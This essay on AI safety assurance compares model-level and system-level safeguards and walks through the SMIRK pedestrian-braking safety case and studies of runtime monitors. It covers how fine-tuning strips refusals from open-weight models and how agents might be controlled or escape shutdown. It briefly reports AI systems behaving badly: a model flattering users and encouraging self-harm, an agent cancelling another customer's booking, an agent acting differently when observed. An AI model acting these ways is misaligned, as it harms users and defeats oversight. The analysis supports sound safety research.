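The best argument for working on the model itself is that a change to it reaches every product that uses it. Suppose 5,000 products use the same general-purpose model and nine in ten have a proper filter around it. A change to the model would reach the 500 without one all at once, but a mistake in that change would reach all 5,000. The right behaviour can also differ between products. A model that refuses to discuss lethal doses of a drug may protect a teenager on a chat app but obstruct a nurse on a hospital ward.

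Safeguards outside the model can also be lost when a developer publishes its weights, the learned numbers that make it work, because anybody can then run a copy. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) explain in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that users can trivially switch off any filters the developer supplies with such a model. The developer can't recall the copies or monitor how people use them. OpenAI hosts GPT-4o itself, so it was able to restore an earlier version after outside testers found that an April 2025 update flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. It can't do the same with gpt-oss-120b, whose weights it has published and which people download over 3 million times a month.

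Users can also use further training to remove refusals that a developer has trained into the model. Leaving dangerous material out of the original training data seems to last longer. Casper and colleagues cite experiments in which this greatly reduced what models knew about biological threats, and one filtering method that used less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the model. Another team found filtering ineffective on gpt-oss. Filtering seems to work for broad fields of science, but less well for narrow topics or for general habits such as rudeness. It is unclear whether it can work for hacking, since attackers and defenders need much the same knowledge. With enough further training, users can undo any safeguard in a model they hold, so a developer can only hope to increase the amount of training required.

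| Measure | Who controls it | After the weights are public | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Leaving dangerous material out of the training data | Developer | Remains, until somebody trains the knowledge back in | Good and bad uses may need the same knowledge |
| Training the model to refuse | Developer | Users can remove it | The model can't see what a request is for |
| Filtering requests and answers | Company that hosts the model | Users can switch it off | The filter can't see what a request is for |
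| Reviewing accounts | Company that hosts the model | No accounts to review on private copies | Often acts after the harm |
| Scanning incoming email | Recipient's email provider | Unchanged | Covers only email |
| Thermal fuse | Toaster maker | Unchanged | Covers only overheating |

So the objection about published weights applies to the outer layers that a developer or hosting company runs, but not to the defences that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend most strongly, which belong to the people under attack.

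Safety should also not be left entirely to the companies that deploy a model, because they lack information the developer has. The developer knows what the training data contained, which dangerous abilities its testers found and what changed in the last update. Deployers mostly depend on what the developer publishes, and Casper and colleagues note that model cards, the documents that describe a model, often omit details such as how much data the developer filtered out. The deployer knows who its users are and what they do with the answers, so each company needs information from the other to write a convincing safety case.

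### Looking for evidence in the whole system

Dietterich summarises Leveson's broader view that safety is a control problem. Controllers have to keep the system within safe limits while pressures such as budget cuts, staff reductions and new road conditions push it towards those limits. The controllers are mostly people, from operators to regulators.

Systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA) turns this view into a procedure. Analysts list unacceptable losses and the hazards that could lead to them. They then draw a diagram of the controllers, the actions each can take and the feedback each receives. In the hinge factory, the quality engineer is a controller, stopping the line is an action and the weekly count of breakages is feedback.

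For each action, the analysts ask how it could be unsafe. The engineer might fail to stop the line when cracked hinges are getting through. She might stop it needlessly, and the warehouse might then ship uninspected stock to fill the gap. She might stop it too late, or restart it before anybody has replaced the worn mould. The analysts then look for causes, including one that no test of the model would reveal. The load test happens three weeks after casting, so the engineer will stop the line late even if she, the model and the counting program all do what they should.

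*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) applies STPA to a typical AI company in which an agent writes code for the company's own systems. The controllers are a safety team, a software engineer and the agent, which acts on the code. The safety team can shut down a running agent, but the command is unsafe if it arrives after the agent has done the damage, either because the company's approval procedure is slow or because the warning is waiting in a queue. Carlucci and colleagues also question whether a monitoring delay of 30 minutes is short enough. An agent that runs one command every ten seconds would run 180 in that time.

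They used a related method to examine published safety frameworks and regulations, and found four control actions with no named person or team to carry them out. One was pausing or restricting a model, although the documents did name somebody who could expand a deployment. A company may well have an unpublished arrangement, but outsiders can't check it.

Carlucci and colleagues based these findings on public documents and did not confirm that any of the hazards occurs in a real company. Only the developers have the data to do that. Other analysts would probably have drawn a different diagram and found different hazards. A language model also drafted the candidate causes in this study. The study is good evidence that tests of a model leave some possible hazards unchecked, but weak evidence about how often those hazards occur.

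Evidence on the whole system also accumulates slowly when harm is rare. At its permitted limit, the hinge factory sends one cracked hinge to a customer every ten working days. That averages 5 in ten weeks, or 10 if the rate has doubled. Even at the permitted rate, chance will produce 8 or more about one time in eight, and the factory only knows about the hinges that customers report. A test on 2,000 photographs of cracked hinges measures the model's detection rate to within about one percentage point in an afternoon. If more hinges start breaking in the load test, the factory also needs to measure the model separately to find out whether the model or the mould is the cause.

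Outcomes can also mislead. Dietterich imagines a self-driving car that must stay at least two metres from pedestrians. If a pedestrian jumps out of the way, the car's records show that it kept its distance and the monitor reports no problem, even though the pedestrian prevented the violation. He proposes counting such cases as near misses, which requires estimating what would have happened if the pedestrian had stood still.

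### A layered proposal

Lu and Bengio combine both levels in a design for AI agents, published in September 2026. People first set the agent's goal, its limits, the harms they won't accept and the decisions that need human approval. Software called a scaffold plans and proposes actions, and a harness controls which tools, permissions and network connections the agent can use.

Before any action with serious consequences, a separate model estimates what would happen, while other checks confirm that the agent has authority to act and has the right target. For example, if the agent proposes a software patch, the model estimates how likely the patch is to fix the fault, interrupt an essential service or open a new weakness. The harness compares those estimates with preset limits and can then allow the action, add restrictions, ask for another plan, refer the decision to a person or switch to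 a safe fallback.

A capable agent may detect that it is being observed and change its behaviour, so a second monitor receives copies of its actions through a one-way channel that the agent can't reach. This monitor reports to people or to an independent control and never intervenes itself.

The separate model, the "Predictor", is from Bengio's own Scientist AI project. Its developers intend to train it only to estimate what the evidence supports, without rewarding it for the effects of its predictions, so that it has no incentive to manipulate anyone. The quality of the harness therefore depends on model-level work to make the Predictor trustworthy.

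Lu and Bengio also treat the boundary between model and system as relative. A developer may assure a model together with its filters as a complete system. A company that buys the package then treats it as one component of a larger system, which needs its own assurance. This removes some of the confusion in the debate, since the developer and the buyer can disagree about whether a filter is "in the model".

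The paper is a proposal and doesn't measure how well the layers work together. It leaves the numerical limits to whoever deploys the agent, as most of the laws and standards do. Its main evidence is a table of ten failure modes from recent incidents. It places five mainly at the system level, two at the model level and three at both. I wouldn't read much into the count, because one incident can appear in several rows. In one case, a man asked an agent whether it could move him up the waiting list for a gym class, and it cancelled another customer's reservation. The gym's booking software could have prevented this by checking who owned the reservation, and so could the model by asking the man first.

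### Observations that would favour each side

The claim about definition concerns the meaning of a word, so no experiment will refute it. The other two claims make predictions.

Researchers could put several models into each of several products and count the harmful outcomes for every combination. Results that differed mainly between products would favour spending on the system around the model, while results that differed mainly between models would favour spending on the model itself. Lu and Bengio report one hint that favours spending on the model, from security tests of Anthropic's Claude models. An older model continued its attack after recognising that the target was probably a real organisation, whereas a newer one stopped. But these were separate incidents, and differences in the surrounding systems could also explain the result.

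Another comparison is possible when a developer publishes the weights of a model about as capable as the hosted ones, because users can then avoid the hosting companies' filters and account reviews. If successful phishing didn't increase afterwards, those measures were probably doing little to prevent it. An increase would show that some of the lost protection had mattered, but not which part, because users can also remove the model's trained refusals. A cleaner test of the model level would be to give skilled testers a large budget to restore dangerous knowledge that a developer had filtered out of the training data. If they failed, or if restoring it cost nearly as much as training a new model, that would be good evidence for protection inside the model.

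To test the claim about evidence, a company could list the hazards found through STPA and the weaknesses found in its model tests, then compare both lists with the incidents of the next two years. STPA would be worth the extra work if many of the incidents appeared only on its list. If model test scores instead predicted which products later caused harm, companies could rely much more on those tests, which are cheaper and faster.

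## One requirement followed through an open braking system

Few companies publish tests of both a model and the system around it, so outsiders can rarely compare the two. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) reports both for SMIRK, a system that automatically brakes for pedestrians in an emergency and exists only in a simulator. Swedish researchers and engineers spent two years on the project and released the code, the complete safety case and 185 GB of images.

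SMIRK is a braking system for a car driving along an empty country road with a forward-facing radar and camera. It applies the brakes at full power if the car is about to hit a pedestrian, and the driver does everything else.

### The six stages of AMLAS

The safety case follows AMLAS, the University of York method that supplied the earlier examples of requirements for a pedestrian detector. In the version that Borg and colleagues used, engineers work through six stages and end up with 34 documents, data sets and other items. Twelve of these are a template and a completed version of each stage's part of the argument. The other 22 include the requirements, data, model, logs and test results.

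| Stage | What engineers do | In SMIRK |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Scope | Decide which system safety requirements the model has to help meet, and in what surroundings | Braking for one pedestrian on a country road |
| 2. Requirements | Turn these into ML safety requirements that they can test | Limits on missed pedestrians and false detections |
| 3. Data | Specify, collect and check the data for training and testing | 5,028 scripted scenes |
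| 4. Learning | Train the model and test it during development | A detector that learned from three simulated adults |
| 5. Verification | Test the model on data that played no part in its development | A woman, a child and a construction worker, none of them in the training data |
| 6. Deployment | Put the model into the system and test them together | 38 scenarios with a moving car |

The argument starts from the claim that the model meets its share of the safety requirements in the surroundings described. Engineers divide this claim into smaller ones until each is supported by a piece of evidence. For example, to support the claim that the data are good enough, they show that the data are relevant, complete, balanced and accurate. If any stage fails, they may have to return to an earlier one.

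Like most of the laws and standards, AMLAS leaves the numbers to the people who apply it.

### From one sentence to four limits

SMIRK's system safety requirement is to start emergency braking if and only if a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. At a workshop, the project partners identified two hazards that would violate this requirement. SMIRK might fail to detect a pedestrian, or it might brake for nothing, which they call ghost braking. They rated a missed pedestrian as more severe but controllable, because the driver can still brake. Ghost braking can also kill, and the driver has almost no chance to counteract it.

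Each hazard led to one ML safety requirement. The pedestrian recognition component must identify pedestrians whenever the radar calculates that a collision is less than four seconds away. It must also reject false detections that don't resemble the training data. The second requirement is narrower than "brake only if", since an object could resemble the training data and still not be a person. Its usefulness also depends on real pedestrians resembling that data closely enough for the monitor to accept them.

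Borg and colleagues then set numerical limits, of which these four matter most:

- The component must identify pedestrians with an accuracy of 93% when they are within 80 metres.
- It may miss at most 7% of pedestrians within 50 metres.
- It may produce at most 0.1% false positives per image within 80 metres, or one in 1,000 images.
- In 99% of sequences of five consecutive images, it may miss a pedestrian within 80 metres at most once.

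The 80 metres roughly match the four seconds. SMIRK works up to 70 km/h, or 19.4 metres per second, so the car covers about 78 metres in four seconds. But SMIRK must also handle pedestrians moving at up to 15 km/h. If one runs straight towards the car at that speed, the two close at 23.6 metres per second and are four seconds apart at 94 metres. The limits don't apply to the first 14 metres of that approach. This gap is probably not serious, because 3.4 seconds remain when the pedestrian comes within 80 metres.

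It is less clear why 93% is safe enough. Borg and colleagues took the figure from an example in the AMLAS guidance and checked that it worked for SMIRK in the simulator. They did not derive it from a limit on how many pedestrians the car may hit, whereas the hinge factory's 95% detection rate followed from the number of cracked hinges allowed to reach customers.

Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, explain how engineers could make this connection for a car that has to recognise stop signs. The engineers first decide how many signs the car may miss per 1,000 miles, perhaps by comparing it with a careful human driver. If it may miss one and passes 500 in that distance, it has to recognise 99.8% of them. The engineers then work out how many images the camera takes of each sign and in how many of them the model must find it.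 The paper's own example ends with a requirement of 95% of images within 80 metres, but doesn't include the calculation behind that figure. Its authors, who developed AMLAS, list how to define precise metrics for ML safety requirements as an open question.

### Do the limits fit together?

Missing a pedestrian in one image usually does no harm. SMIRK processes at least ten images a second, and a car that brakes hard from 70 km/h on dry asphalt needs about 24 metres to stop. Between the four-second point and the last moment at which braking would avoid a collision, the camera takes about 28 images. If each miss were independent of the others, a model that missed 7% of images would practically never miss all 28. The danger comes from misses that occur together, so a limit on sequences of misses is useful.

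The sequence limit is much stricter than the 7% limit. Suppose the model misses 7% of images and the misses are independent. The probability that it misses none in a sequence of five is 0.93⁵, or 69.6%. The probability that it misses exactly one is 5 × 0.07 × 0.93⁴, or 26.2%. The probability that it misses at most one is therefore 95.8%, short of the required 99%. To reach 99%, the model could miss only about 3.3% of images.

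The 7% limit applies within 50 metres and the sequence limit within 80 metres. This hardly affects the comparison, because an accuracy of 93% allows about the same share of errors out to 80 metres. An engineer who monitored only the 7% limit could see a miss rate of 5% and conclude that nothing was wrong, even though about 2.3% of sequences would contain two or more misses.

Real misses are not independent, because two images taken a tenth of a second apart look almost the same. At the other extreme, the model might miss either all five images in a sequence or none. In that case, 7% of sequences would fail, and the model would need a miss rate of 1% to meet the requirement.

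SMIRK's test results are closer to this second case. On the verification data, the detector without its monitor missed about 0.13% of images within 80 metres. If those misses had been independent, about one sequence in 57,000 would have contained two or more, but about one in 760 did. Combining successive images therefore makes up for a model's errors much less than it would if the misses were independent.

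### A monitor that can only cancel braking

When the radar detects an object less than four seconds away, SMIRK sends the latest camera image to the detector, a YOLOv5 model that draws boxes around pedestrians. If the detector finds somebody, a runtime monitor checks the result before the brakes act. Otherwise, SMIRK does not brake.

The monitor has two parts. One is an autoencoder, a second model that checks for unfamiliar input. The other is a rule engine, which applies handwritten rules about what is physically plausible, such as that pedestrians stay on the ground. SMIRK brakes only if its confidence after these checks is high enough.

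The monitor can therefore prevent ghost braking, but it can't recover a pedestrian the detector missed. It can also add misses by rejecting real people. Borg and colleagues consider it acceptable for SMIRK to do nothing after a rejection because the driver is still in control, so the safety case depends on an attentive driver. A driverless car would need a different justification for doing nothing.

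The autoencoder compresses the picture of the detected object to 1,024 numbers, about 3% of its original size, then tries to reconstruct the picture from them. It learned to do this from the training images, so it reconstructs similar pictures well and unfamiliar ones badly. SMIRK measures the average squared difference between the original and the reconstruction. If the difference is above 0.004, the monitor rejects the object.

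The developers chose that threshold using a set of images that showed mostly pedestrians, with a few cylinders as unfamiliar objects. They set it so that the number of rejected images roughly equalled the number of images with cylinders. This means that for every cylinder the monitor wrongly accepts, it wrongly rejects about one pedestrian, although the workshop had rated the two hazards differently in both severity and controllability. Cylinders appeared in only 0.23% of the development images, so the threshold is probably based on fewer than 100 pictures of a single shape.

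The developers made three other choices that affect what the monitor catches:

- They first gave the autoencoder the whole camera image. This was promising for large changes such as nightfall or heavy fog, but a cone or a cylinder was too small a part of the picture to stand out. They switched to the contents of the detector's box, which worked better for objects but presumably makes the monitor less sensitive to changes in the rest of the scene.
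- The autoencoder couldn't reliably tell cylinders from pedestrians at close range, so SMIRK doesn't use it for objects less than 10 metres away.
- Once the monitor has rejected an object, it keeps rejecting it. The detector can correct a miss in the next image, but a pedestrian whom the monitor wrongly rejects stays rejected.

### What the model tests found

Engineers from Infotiv, a company in the project that had not helped to develop the model, ran the verification tests on 208,884 images. Borg and colleagues report results for the detector alone and with the autoencoder:

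| Measure | Limit in the requirement | Detector alone | With the autoencoder |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct detections within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Misses within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False positives per image within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Five-image sequences with two or more misses, within 80 m | At most 1% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The detector alone produces too many false positives. Adding the autoencoder brings them well below the limit but increases misses within 50 metres about eighteenfold.

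The last row fails the requirement, which allows two or more misses in at most 1% of sequences. The combination that SMIRK uses has them in 2.3%. Borg and colleagues recorded the requirement as met because they tested it against a limit of 3%. This may be a slip between two documents, but many people handle a requirement before it is tested, and here the looser limit changed the result. Anyone can find the discrepancy because the whole safety case is public, whereas in a company an internal reviewer would have to catch it.

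The average also does not show which people the monitor rejects. The autoencoder added 2,762 misses, all within 50 metres. In the published breakdown, 13 of these involved women, 203 involved children and 2,546 involved men. The only man in the verification data was the construction worker. The autoencoder was trained on three adults in casual or business clothes, so he probably looked unlike the people in its training data.

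Judging by the published counts, each of the three pedestrians appears in about 30,700 images within 50 metres. The system missed the worker in about 2,600 of his, an estimated miss rate of 8.5%. That is above the 7% limit, although the average for all three is only 3.2%. Reviewers inspecting the requirements had added one that pedestrians within 50 metres must be identified whatever their appearance. Borg and colleagues did examine children separately, because the system had the most trouble with them, and found that the results met the limits. But with the monitor switched on, the worker had the worst results at close range.

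The false positive rate is also less reassuring because it depends on the mix of test images. About 97% of the verification images contain a pedestrian, and only about 1,000 show a cube or a pyramid. Subtracting the false positives on pedestrian images from the total leaves about 456 on those 1,000 images, so the detector alone mistook a shape for a person in nearly half of them. On a road where most objects in front of the car are not people, its false positive rate would be far above 0.21% per image. The autoencoder rejected all the shapes, so the low rate in actual use depends almost entirely on the monitor.

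The detector has its own threshold, and SMIRK counts an object as a pedestrian when the confidence score is above 0.448. The developers chose this value to keep false positives at 0.1% on the development data, where the only non-human object was the cylinder. The rate was higher for other objects, at 0.42% in an earlier test with cones and spheres.

### What the braking tests found

For the system tests, a simulated car drove towards a pedestrian or an object. The pedestrian tests had 2,430 possible combinations of starting position, speed, direction and appearance. The testers picked 25 that covered every pair of values at least once, and another 13 for objects. They repeated all 38 with random changes of up to 10%. SMIRK passed every test, braking for every pedestrian and never for an object.

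The car still hit two of the pedestrians in the original 25 scenarios. One started 15 metres in front of the car, which was travelling at 11 metres per second, and SMIRK cut the speed to about 3 metres per second before the impact. The other ran towards the car from 20 metres away, and the car had slowed only from 16 to 15.99 metres per second (58 km/h) when it hit her. Both scenarios count as passes because SMIRK started braking, as the requirement specifies.

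In the second collision, the test recorded no delay, yet the brakes must have had almost no time to work. With the pedestrian running at 3 metres per second, about one second passed before the impact, and a car that brakes hard can lose 7 or 8 metres per second in that time. The testers measured delay from the moment the radar first reported less than four seconds to a collision, so a late radar report could explain the result without adding to the measured delay. A slow response from the brakes could also explain it. Either way, tests of the detector on single images would not have revealed the problem.

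Model tests can also exaggerate a problem. They count a detection as correct only if the area shared by the detector's box and the true box is at least half the total area the two boxes cover. A child 80 metres away fills only a few pixels, so a small error in the box is enough to fail. The test then records a false positive, although braking for that child would be right. Since the autoencoder rejected every shape, the remaining false positives were badly fitting boxes around real people, and none was a case of ghost braking.

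The system tests were more reassuring about the construction worker than the model tests, but they provide little evidence. He appeared in 4 of the 25 scenarios, or 8 runs including the repeats, and SMIRK braked each time. If it failed to brake for him in one encounter out of twelve, it would still pass all 8 runs about half the time.

The car's speed may matter too. At 70 km/h, SMIRK first has to decide at about 78 metres, and the autoencoder did not reject any pedestrians at that distance. Below 45 km/h, the four-second point for a pedestrian who isn't approaching the car is less than 50 metres away, where the autoencoder did reject pedestrians. At any speed, somebody who steps into the road late can appear within that range. The model tests used a stationary car, so they can't show how often this would lead to a collision. More low-speed system tests with the worker would show this with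 fairly little effort.

### What a simulated road leaves out

Borg and colleagues chose an easy operational design domain so that they could finish a complete safety case. The road has a single lane and clear markings, the weather is clear, and the sun is overhead. There is no other traffic and at most one pedestrian, who is upright and either stands still or moves in a straight line at a constant speed. SMIRK is not designed for a person lying in the road.

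The simulator is easier still, because it contains only what somebody has scripted. Hardly anything varies except the clouds. A camera on a real road would record signs, animals, shadows and parked cars, which developers could use to teach the model what isn't a pedestrian. The simulated radar is simplified too, with one signature for every pedestrian and another for all the shapes. Borg and colleagues acknowledge that more realistic signatures could change the results of the system tests. They also warn against ever using SMIRK in a real vehicle.

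Nobody has years of operating data on SMIRK, so its safety case can't show what happens as cameras age or clothing changes. The claim that it will keep meeting its requirements in use rests on the runtime monitor and the integration tests. The published design has no programme for monitoring trends over time, with an alert threshold and an engineer who responds to alerts. A manufacturer could add one by counting the objects the monitor rejects per 1,000 kilometres and having somebody examine a sample of them. If road workers changed uniform, that count might rise before anybody was hurt.

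The project also had difficulty naming who was responsible for what. Its industrial partners were very reluctant to put their names to anything that might suggest liability, and Borg and colleagues say that legal discussions can completely stall such projects. They therefore removed most traces of which partner had done what, and stated that users bear all the risk. This was sensible for publishing a research system, but a manufacturer that sells a real braking system can't do the same, because somebody has to approve the thresholds and answer for them.

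### How AMLAS has changed since

In 2025, Paterson and colleagues published a version of AMLAS that revises the deployment stage, where SMIRK's safety case is thinnest. Engineers start this stage by recording their assumptions about the hardware, the software and the model's inputs. They check these assumptions before release and monitor them afterwards. For example, if engineers compress a model to fit the computer in a car, it can become less accurate, so they have to repeat the verification tests on that computer.

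The new version also distinguishes two kinds of monitoring. Online monitoring compares the model's performance with its safety requirements while the system is running, and the system switches to another component or mode if the model doesn't meet them. Offline monitoring looks for changes in the surroundings or the organisation that make the requirements themselves unsuitable. For online monitoring, SMIRK would have to estimate its miss rate on the road, where nobody labels the pedestrians. Paterson and colleagues list such monitoring mechanisms among the open questions.

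The paper also describes uses of AMLAS outside the car industry, including a wildfire alert system and software that recommends treatment for sepsis. It presents these studies as some evidence that engineers can apply the method, mostly to models trained on labelled examples. Finding out whether AMLAS prevents accidents would require comparing similar products developed with and without it. Generative AI, such as large language models, is outside the paper's main concern, so a company with a chatbot can't simply work through the six stages.

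Paterson and colleagues recommend combining AMLAS, which covers only the machine-learned component, with guidance on the whole system, such as the York team's own SACE. According to Lloyd's Register Foundation's *AAIP launch new guidance on the safety of autonomous systems*, SACE has eight stages and sits above AMLAS. Engineers could also use ISO 21448, as the SMIRK project did.

One of the medical uses shows why requirements may need to change after release. Paterson and colleagues report that a system to support prostate cancer diagnosis, already in clinical use and in trials, had a hazard that its designers had not listed. The system could correctly identify cancer but mark too little of the affected tissue on its map. A monitor that only counted correct diagnoses would have recorded these cases as successes. The discovery of this hazard led to a review of the original hazard analysis.

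## What experiments show about runtime monitors

SMIRK's monitor rejects objects that look unlike its training data, which researchers call out-of-distribution detection. A runtime monitor can instead aim to reject wrong predictions, whether or not the input looks unusual, which they call out-of-model-scope detection. Safety requirements are about wrong predictions, but much of the research tests monitors on unfamiliar inputs, on the assumption that a model does well on inputs that resemble its training data and badly on all others.

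### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong predictions

Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, tested this assumption on models that classify photographs. They paired each of three standard image collections with nine sets of unusual images. Three sets showed things the model had no category for, three were brightened, blurred or pixelated copies of normal images, and three contained adversarial attacks, which are tiny changes designed to make a model fail. They used two networks for each collection, giving 54 scenarios in total.

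The researchers knew which images were unusual, so they could simulate a perfect out-of-distribution detector, which rejects every unusual image and accepts every normal one. They counted how many of the model's errors it caught. Even for images outside the model's categories, it missed more than 7% of the errors in most cases. It did worse on altered images and attacks.

One network's accuracy helps to explain why. It classified 93.7% of the original photographs correctly, but only 55.2% of the brightened ones. In a test with 10,000 of each, the perfect detector would reject every brightened photograph, including 5,520 that the network had classified correctly, and accept every original, including 630 that the network had got wrong. An engineer who saw the detector's perfect score might think the system was safe, although one in eight of the network's errors gets through and more than half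 of the alarms are false.

It is also unclear which images should count as unusual. With milder brightening, the network was still right about 80% of the time. Guérin and colleagues argue that researchers should keep unusual images in the test but score monitors on the model's actual errors, which are easy to count when a test set has correct labels.

The choice of aim also affects which monitor looks best. Guérin and colleagues compared six real monitors and found that Outside-the-Box caught the most errors but did not stand out at detecting unusual images. An organisation that picks a monitor by its published out-of-distribution score may therefore miss the one that catches the most errors.

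Most monitors learn what is normal from the model's training data, which includes some examples that the model itself gets wrong. In the same study, removing those examples raised the share of errors that a simple version of Outside-the-Box caught from 75% to 77%, with almost no change in the share of alarms that flagged real errors.

### Counting what a monitor gains and costs

*Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* proposes three measures. Let S be a score for how safe the events after a prediction are, and M a score for how much of its task the system completes. Write f for the model alone, f+m for the model with its monitor and f* for a model that is always right. Then, averaged over all inputs:

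- Safety gain = S(f+m) − S(f)
- Residual hazard = S(f*) − S(f+m)
- Availability cost = M(f) − M(f+m)

The safety gain and the residual hazard add up to the hazard of the model without a monitor. In the simplest version, the only unsafe event is accepting a wrong prediction, and the only loss of service is rejecting a correct one. Each measure is then a count divided by the number of predictions.

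Suppose a model makes 10,000 predictions, of which 500 are wrong. The monitor rejects 400 of the wrong ones and 950 of the correct ones. This leaves 100 errors among 8,650 accepted predictions, so the error rate falls from 5% to about 1.2%.

The safety gain is 0.04, the residual hazard 0.01 and the availability cost 0.095. The availability cost leaves out the 400 wrong predictions that the monitor rejects, because rejecting them loses nothing useful. But users still go without 13.5% of the answers, and a person or another system has to handle all 1,350 rejected cases. Only about 30% of the alarms are for wrong predictions.

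That share gets worse if the model improves. If only 50 of the 10,000 predictions were wrong and the monitor worked as before, it would reject 40 wrong predictions and 995 correct ones. Fewer than 4% of the alarms would then be real, which would make alert fatigue likely.

A poor monitor can do more harm than good when the model is already accurate. Ferreira, Guiochet and colleagues (2021), in *Benchmarking Safety Monitors for Image Classifiers with Machine Learning*, tested three monitors on 79 test sets and concluded that they were no more accurate than a random monitor. On a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is always right, the model alone scored 0.96 on ordinary pictures of traffic signs, and adding a monitor lowered the score to between 0.50 and 0.64. The model was small and old-fashioned even then, so these results are weak evidence of how well today's monitors perform.

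### When the monitor and the model fail together

In the example above, the monitor caught 80% of the errors. Suppose that 300 of the 500 errors come from inputs that mislead the monitor too, such as cracks too faint to show in a photograph. The monitor catches none of those 300 and still catches 80% of the other 200.

| Measure | Original example | With shared failures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Errors caught | 400 of 500 (80%) | 160 of 500 (32%) |
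| Correct predictions rejected | 950 of 9,500 (10%) | 950 of 9,500 (10%) |
| Alarms that are real | 30% | 14% |
| Errors among accepted predictions | 100 of 8,650 (1.2%) | 340 of 8,890 (3.8%) |
| All predictions rejected | 13.5% | 11.1% |
| Safety gain | 0.04 | 0.016 |
| Residual hazard | 0.01 | 0.034 |
| Availability cost | 0.095 | 0.095 |

More than three times as many errors get through. The number of alarms falls from 1,350 to 1,110, so someone watching only the alarm count might think the system had improved.

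This is a particular concern when a company uses one language model to check another. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that language models tend to make the same mistakes, especially if they come from the same developer or share a base architecture. More accurate models also had more correlated errors. If a company replaces both its chatbot and its checker with better models, the checker may therefore catch a smaller share of the errors the chatbot still makes.

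Adding more checkers helps less when their errors are correlated. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, studied ten language models acting as judges and found an average correlation of 0.21 between their errors. By a standard formula, n judges with an average correlation of ρ provide as much information as n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. For ten judges this is 10/2.89, or about 3.5, which matches the paper's reported figure. If the correlation stayed at 0.21, even a thousand judges would be equivalent to fewer than five independent ones.

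Using a different kind of checker may not solve the problem either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with decision models, a cheaper and faster type of automated judge. The language models made nearly all of the same confident errors as one decision model, even at high effort. Some of these "errors" may reflect unclear conventions or disagreement among the human raters, and the study could not separate the possible causes.

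All three studies tested models that answered questions or graded text, and none measured how many bad answers a filter stops in a live product. They do suggest that a company should test such a filter on mistakes its own chatbot has made, because bad answers from elsewhere may be much easier to catch.

### Choosing a threshold for threats nobody has seen

Most monitors give each prediction a score for how suspicious it is, and engineers have to choose a threshold for rejecting predictions. Researchers often avoid choosing one by reporting the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong prediction gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen correct one. If the AUROC is high, a good threshold probably exists, but engineers may still fail to find it.

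Dang, Delmas and colleagues (2024), in *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?*, compared four sets of images that engineers could use to choose the threshold:

- normal images only
- normal images and examples of the threat that the monitor will face
- normal images and examples of eight other threats
- normal images and examples of all nine threats

The study tested 24 combinations of image dataset, neural network and monitor against nine threats. With four tuning sets and two rules for choosing the best threshold, this gave 1,728 results.

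Monitors did best when the engineers had examples of the threat the monitor would face and of no other threat. Adding examples of the eight other threats made the results worse, apparently because they outnumbered the relevant ones. If engineers don't know what the threat will be, Dang and colleagues recommend tuning on normal images alone.

Monitors are most useful against threats that engineers haven't thought of, because engineers can usually add examples of known threats to the model's training data. Many published results come from monitors tuned on the same kind of threat as in the test, so they probably overstate how well monitors protect against unexpected threats.

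The rule for picking the threshold also matters. F1, a common choice, balances the share of errors caught against the share of alarms that are real. In early trials, thresholds chosen this way made the monitor reject every image in 116 of 864 cases. Dang and colleagues corrected this by balancing the numbers of right and wrong predictions in the tuning set. They also tried the g-mean, the square root of the product of the share of errors caught and the share of correct predictions accepted.

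The choice of tuning set and rule greatly affected how one of their monitors performed, even though its AUROC was 0.848 throughout. With one combination, it caught 97% of errors but accepted only 55% of correct predictions. With another, it caught 61% of errors and accepted 84% of correct predictions.

On the invented 10,000 predictions, the more cautious threshold would catch 179 more errors but reject about 2,790 more correct predictions. It is worth using only if a missed error does at least 16 times as much harm as a false alarm. Missing a cracked ladder hinge easily meets that condition, but missing a chatbot's mistake about a shop's opening hours may not. F1 and the g-mean don't include these harms, so the organisation has to estimate them itself.

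A threshold that works in validation can also fail in later runs. *RESCUE* (2026) tested monitors for robots whose models turn camera images and instructions into movements. It set one monitor's threshold to give false alarms in 5% of validation runs, but the monitor gave false alarms in 26.5% of test runs.

*Streaming Failure Forecasting* (2026) proposes adjusting the threshold after deployment. In simulation, this kept false alarms at 8% to 9% of successful runs, compared with 8% to 23% for a fixed method. When several conditions changed at once, false alarms rose to between 19% and 37% of successful runs, even with the adjustable threshold.

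The adjustment has to use successful runs only. When the researchers also updated the threshold after failures, false alarms fell to 0.5%, but the share of failing runs that the monitor flagged fell from 94% to 29%. In effect, failures had come to count as normal. Using only successful runs requires knowing which runs succeeded, which is easy if a robot either picks up a cup or drops it, but much harder where ground truth is late or missing.

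Calibration also needs enough runs. The researchers had only five calibration runs with a real robot, so they could not set a threshold for a 10% false alarm rate. If engineers put the threshold just beyond the most suspicious of five normal runs, the next normal run still has a one in six chance of exceeding it. They would need at least nine runs to reduce that chance to one in ten.

### From single checks to whole tasks

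A monitor that is rarely wrong on a single input can often be wrong at least once during a whole task. A language model writes its answer in steps, and a monitor can check the text after each one. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) defines the false alarm risk as the probability that a safe answer's safety score falls below the threshold at any step. Suppose a monitor raises a false alarm at 0.1% of steps. If the steps were independent, it would interrupt 39% of safe answers that are 500 steps long. Neighbouring steps aren't independent, just as SMIRK's successive images aren't, so the real figure would be lower, but a company should still measure false alarms per answer.

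*Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* tests a monitor in a simulated car. A pedestrian steps out from between parked cars while faults such as smoke, rain or missing pixels spoil the camera image. The monitor stops the car if the image contrast is too low or if a detected object appears in an implausible way.

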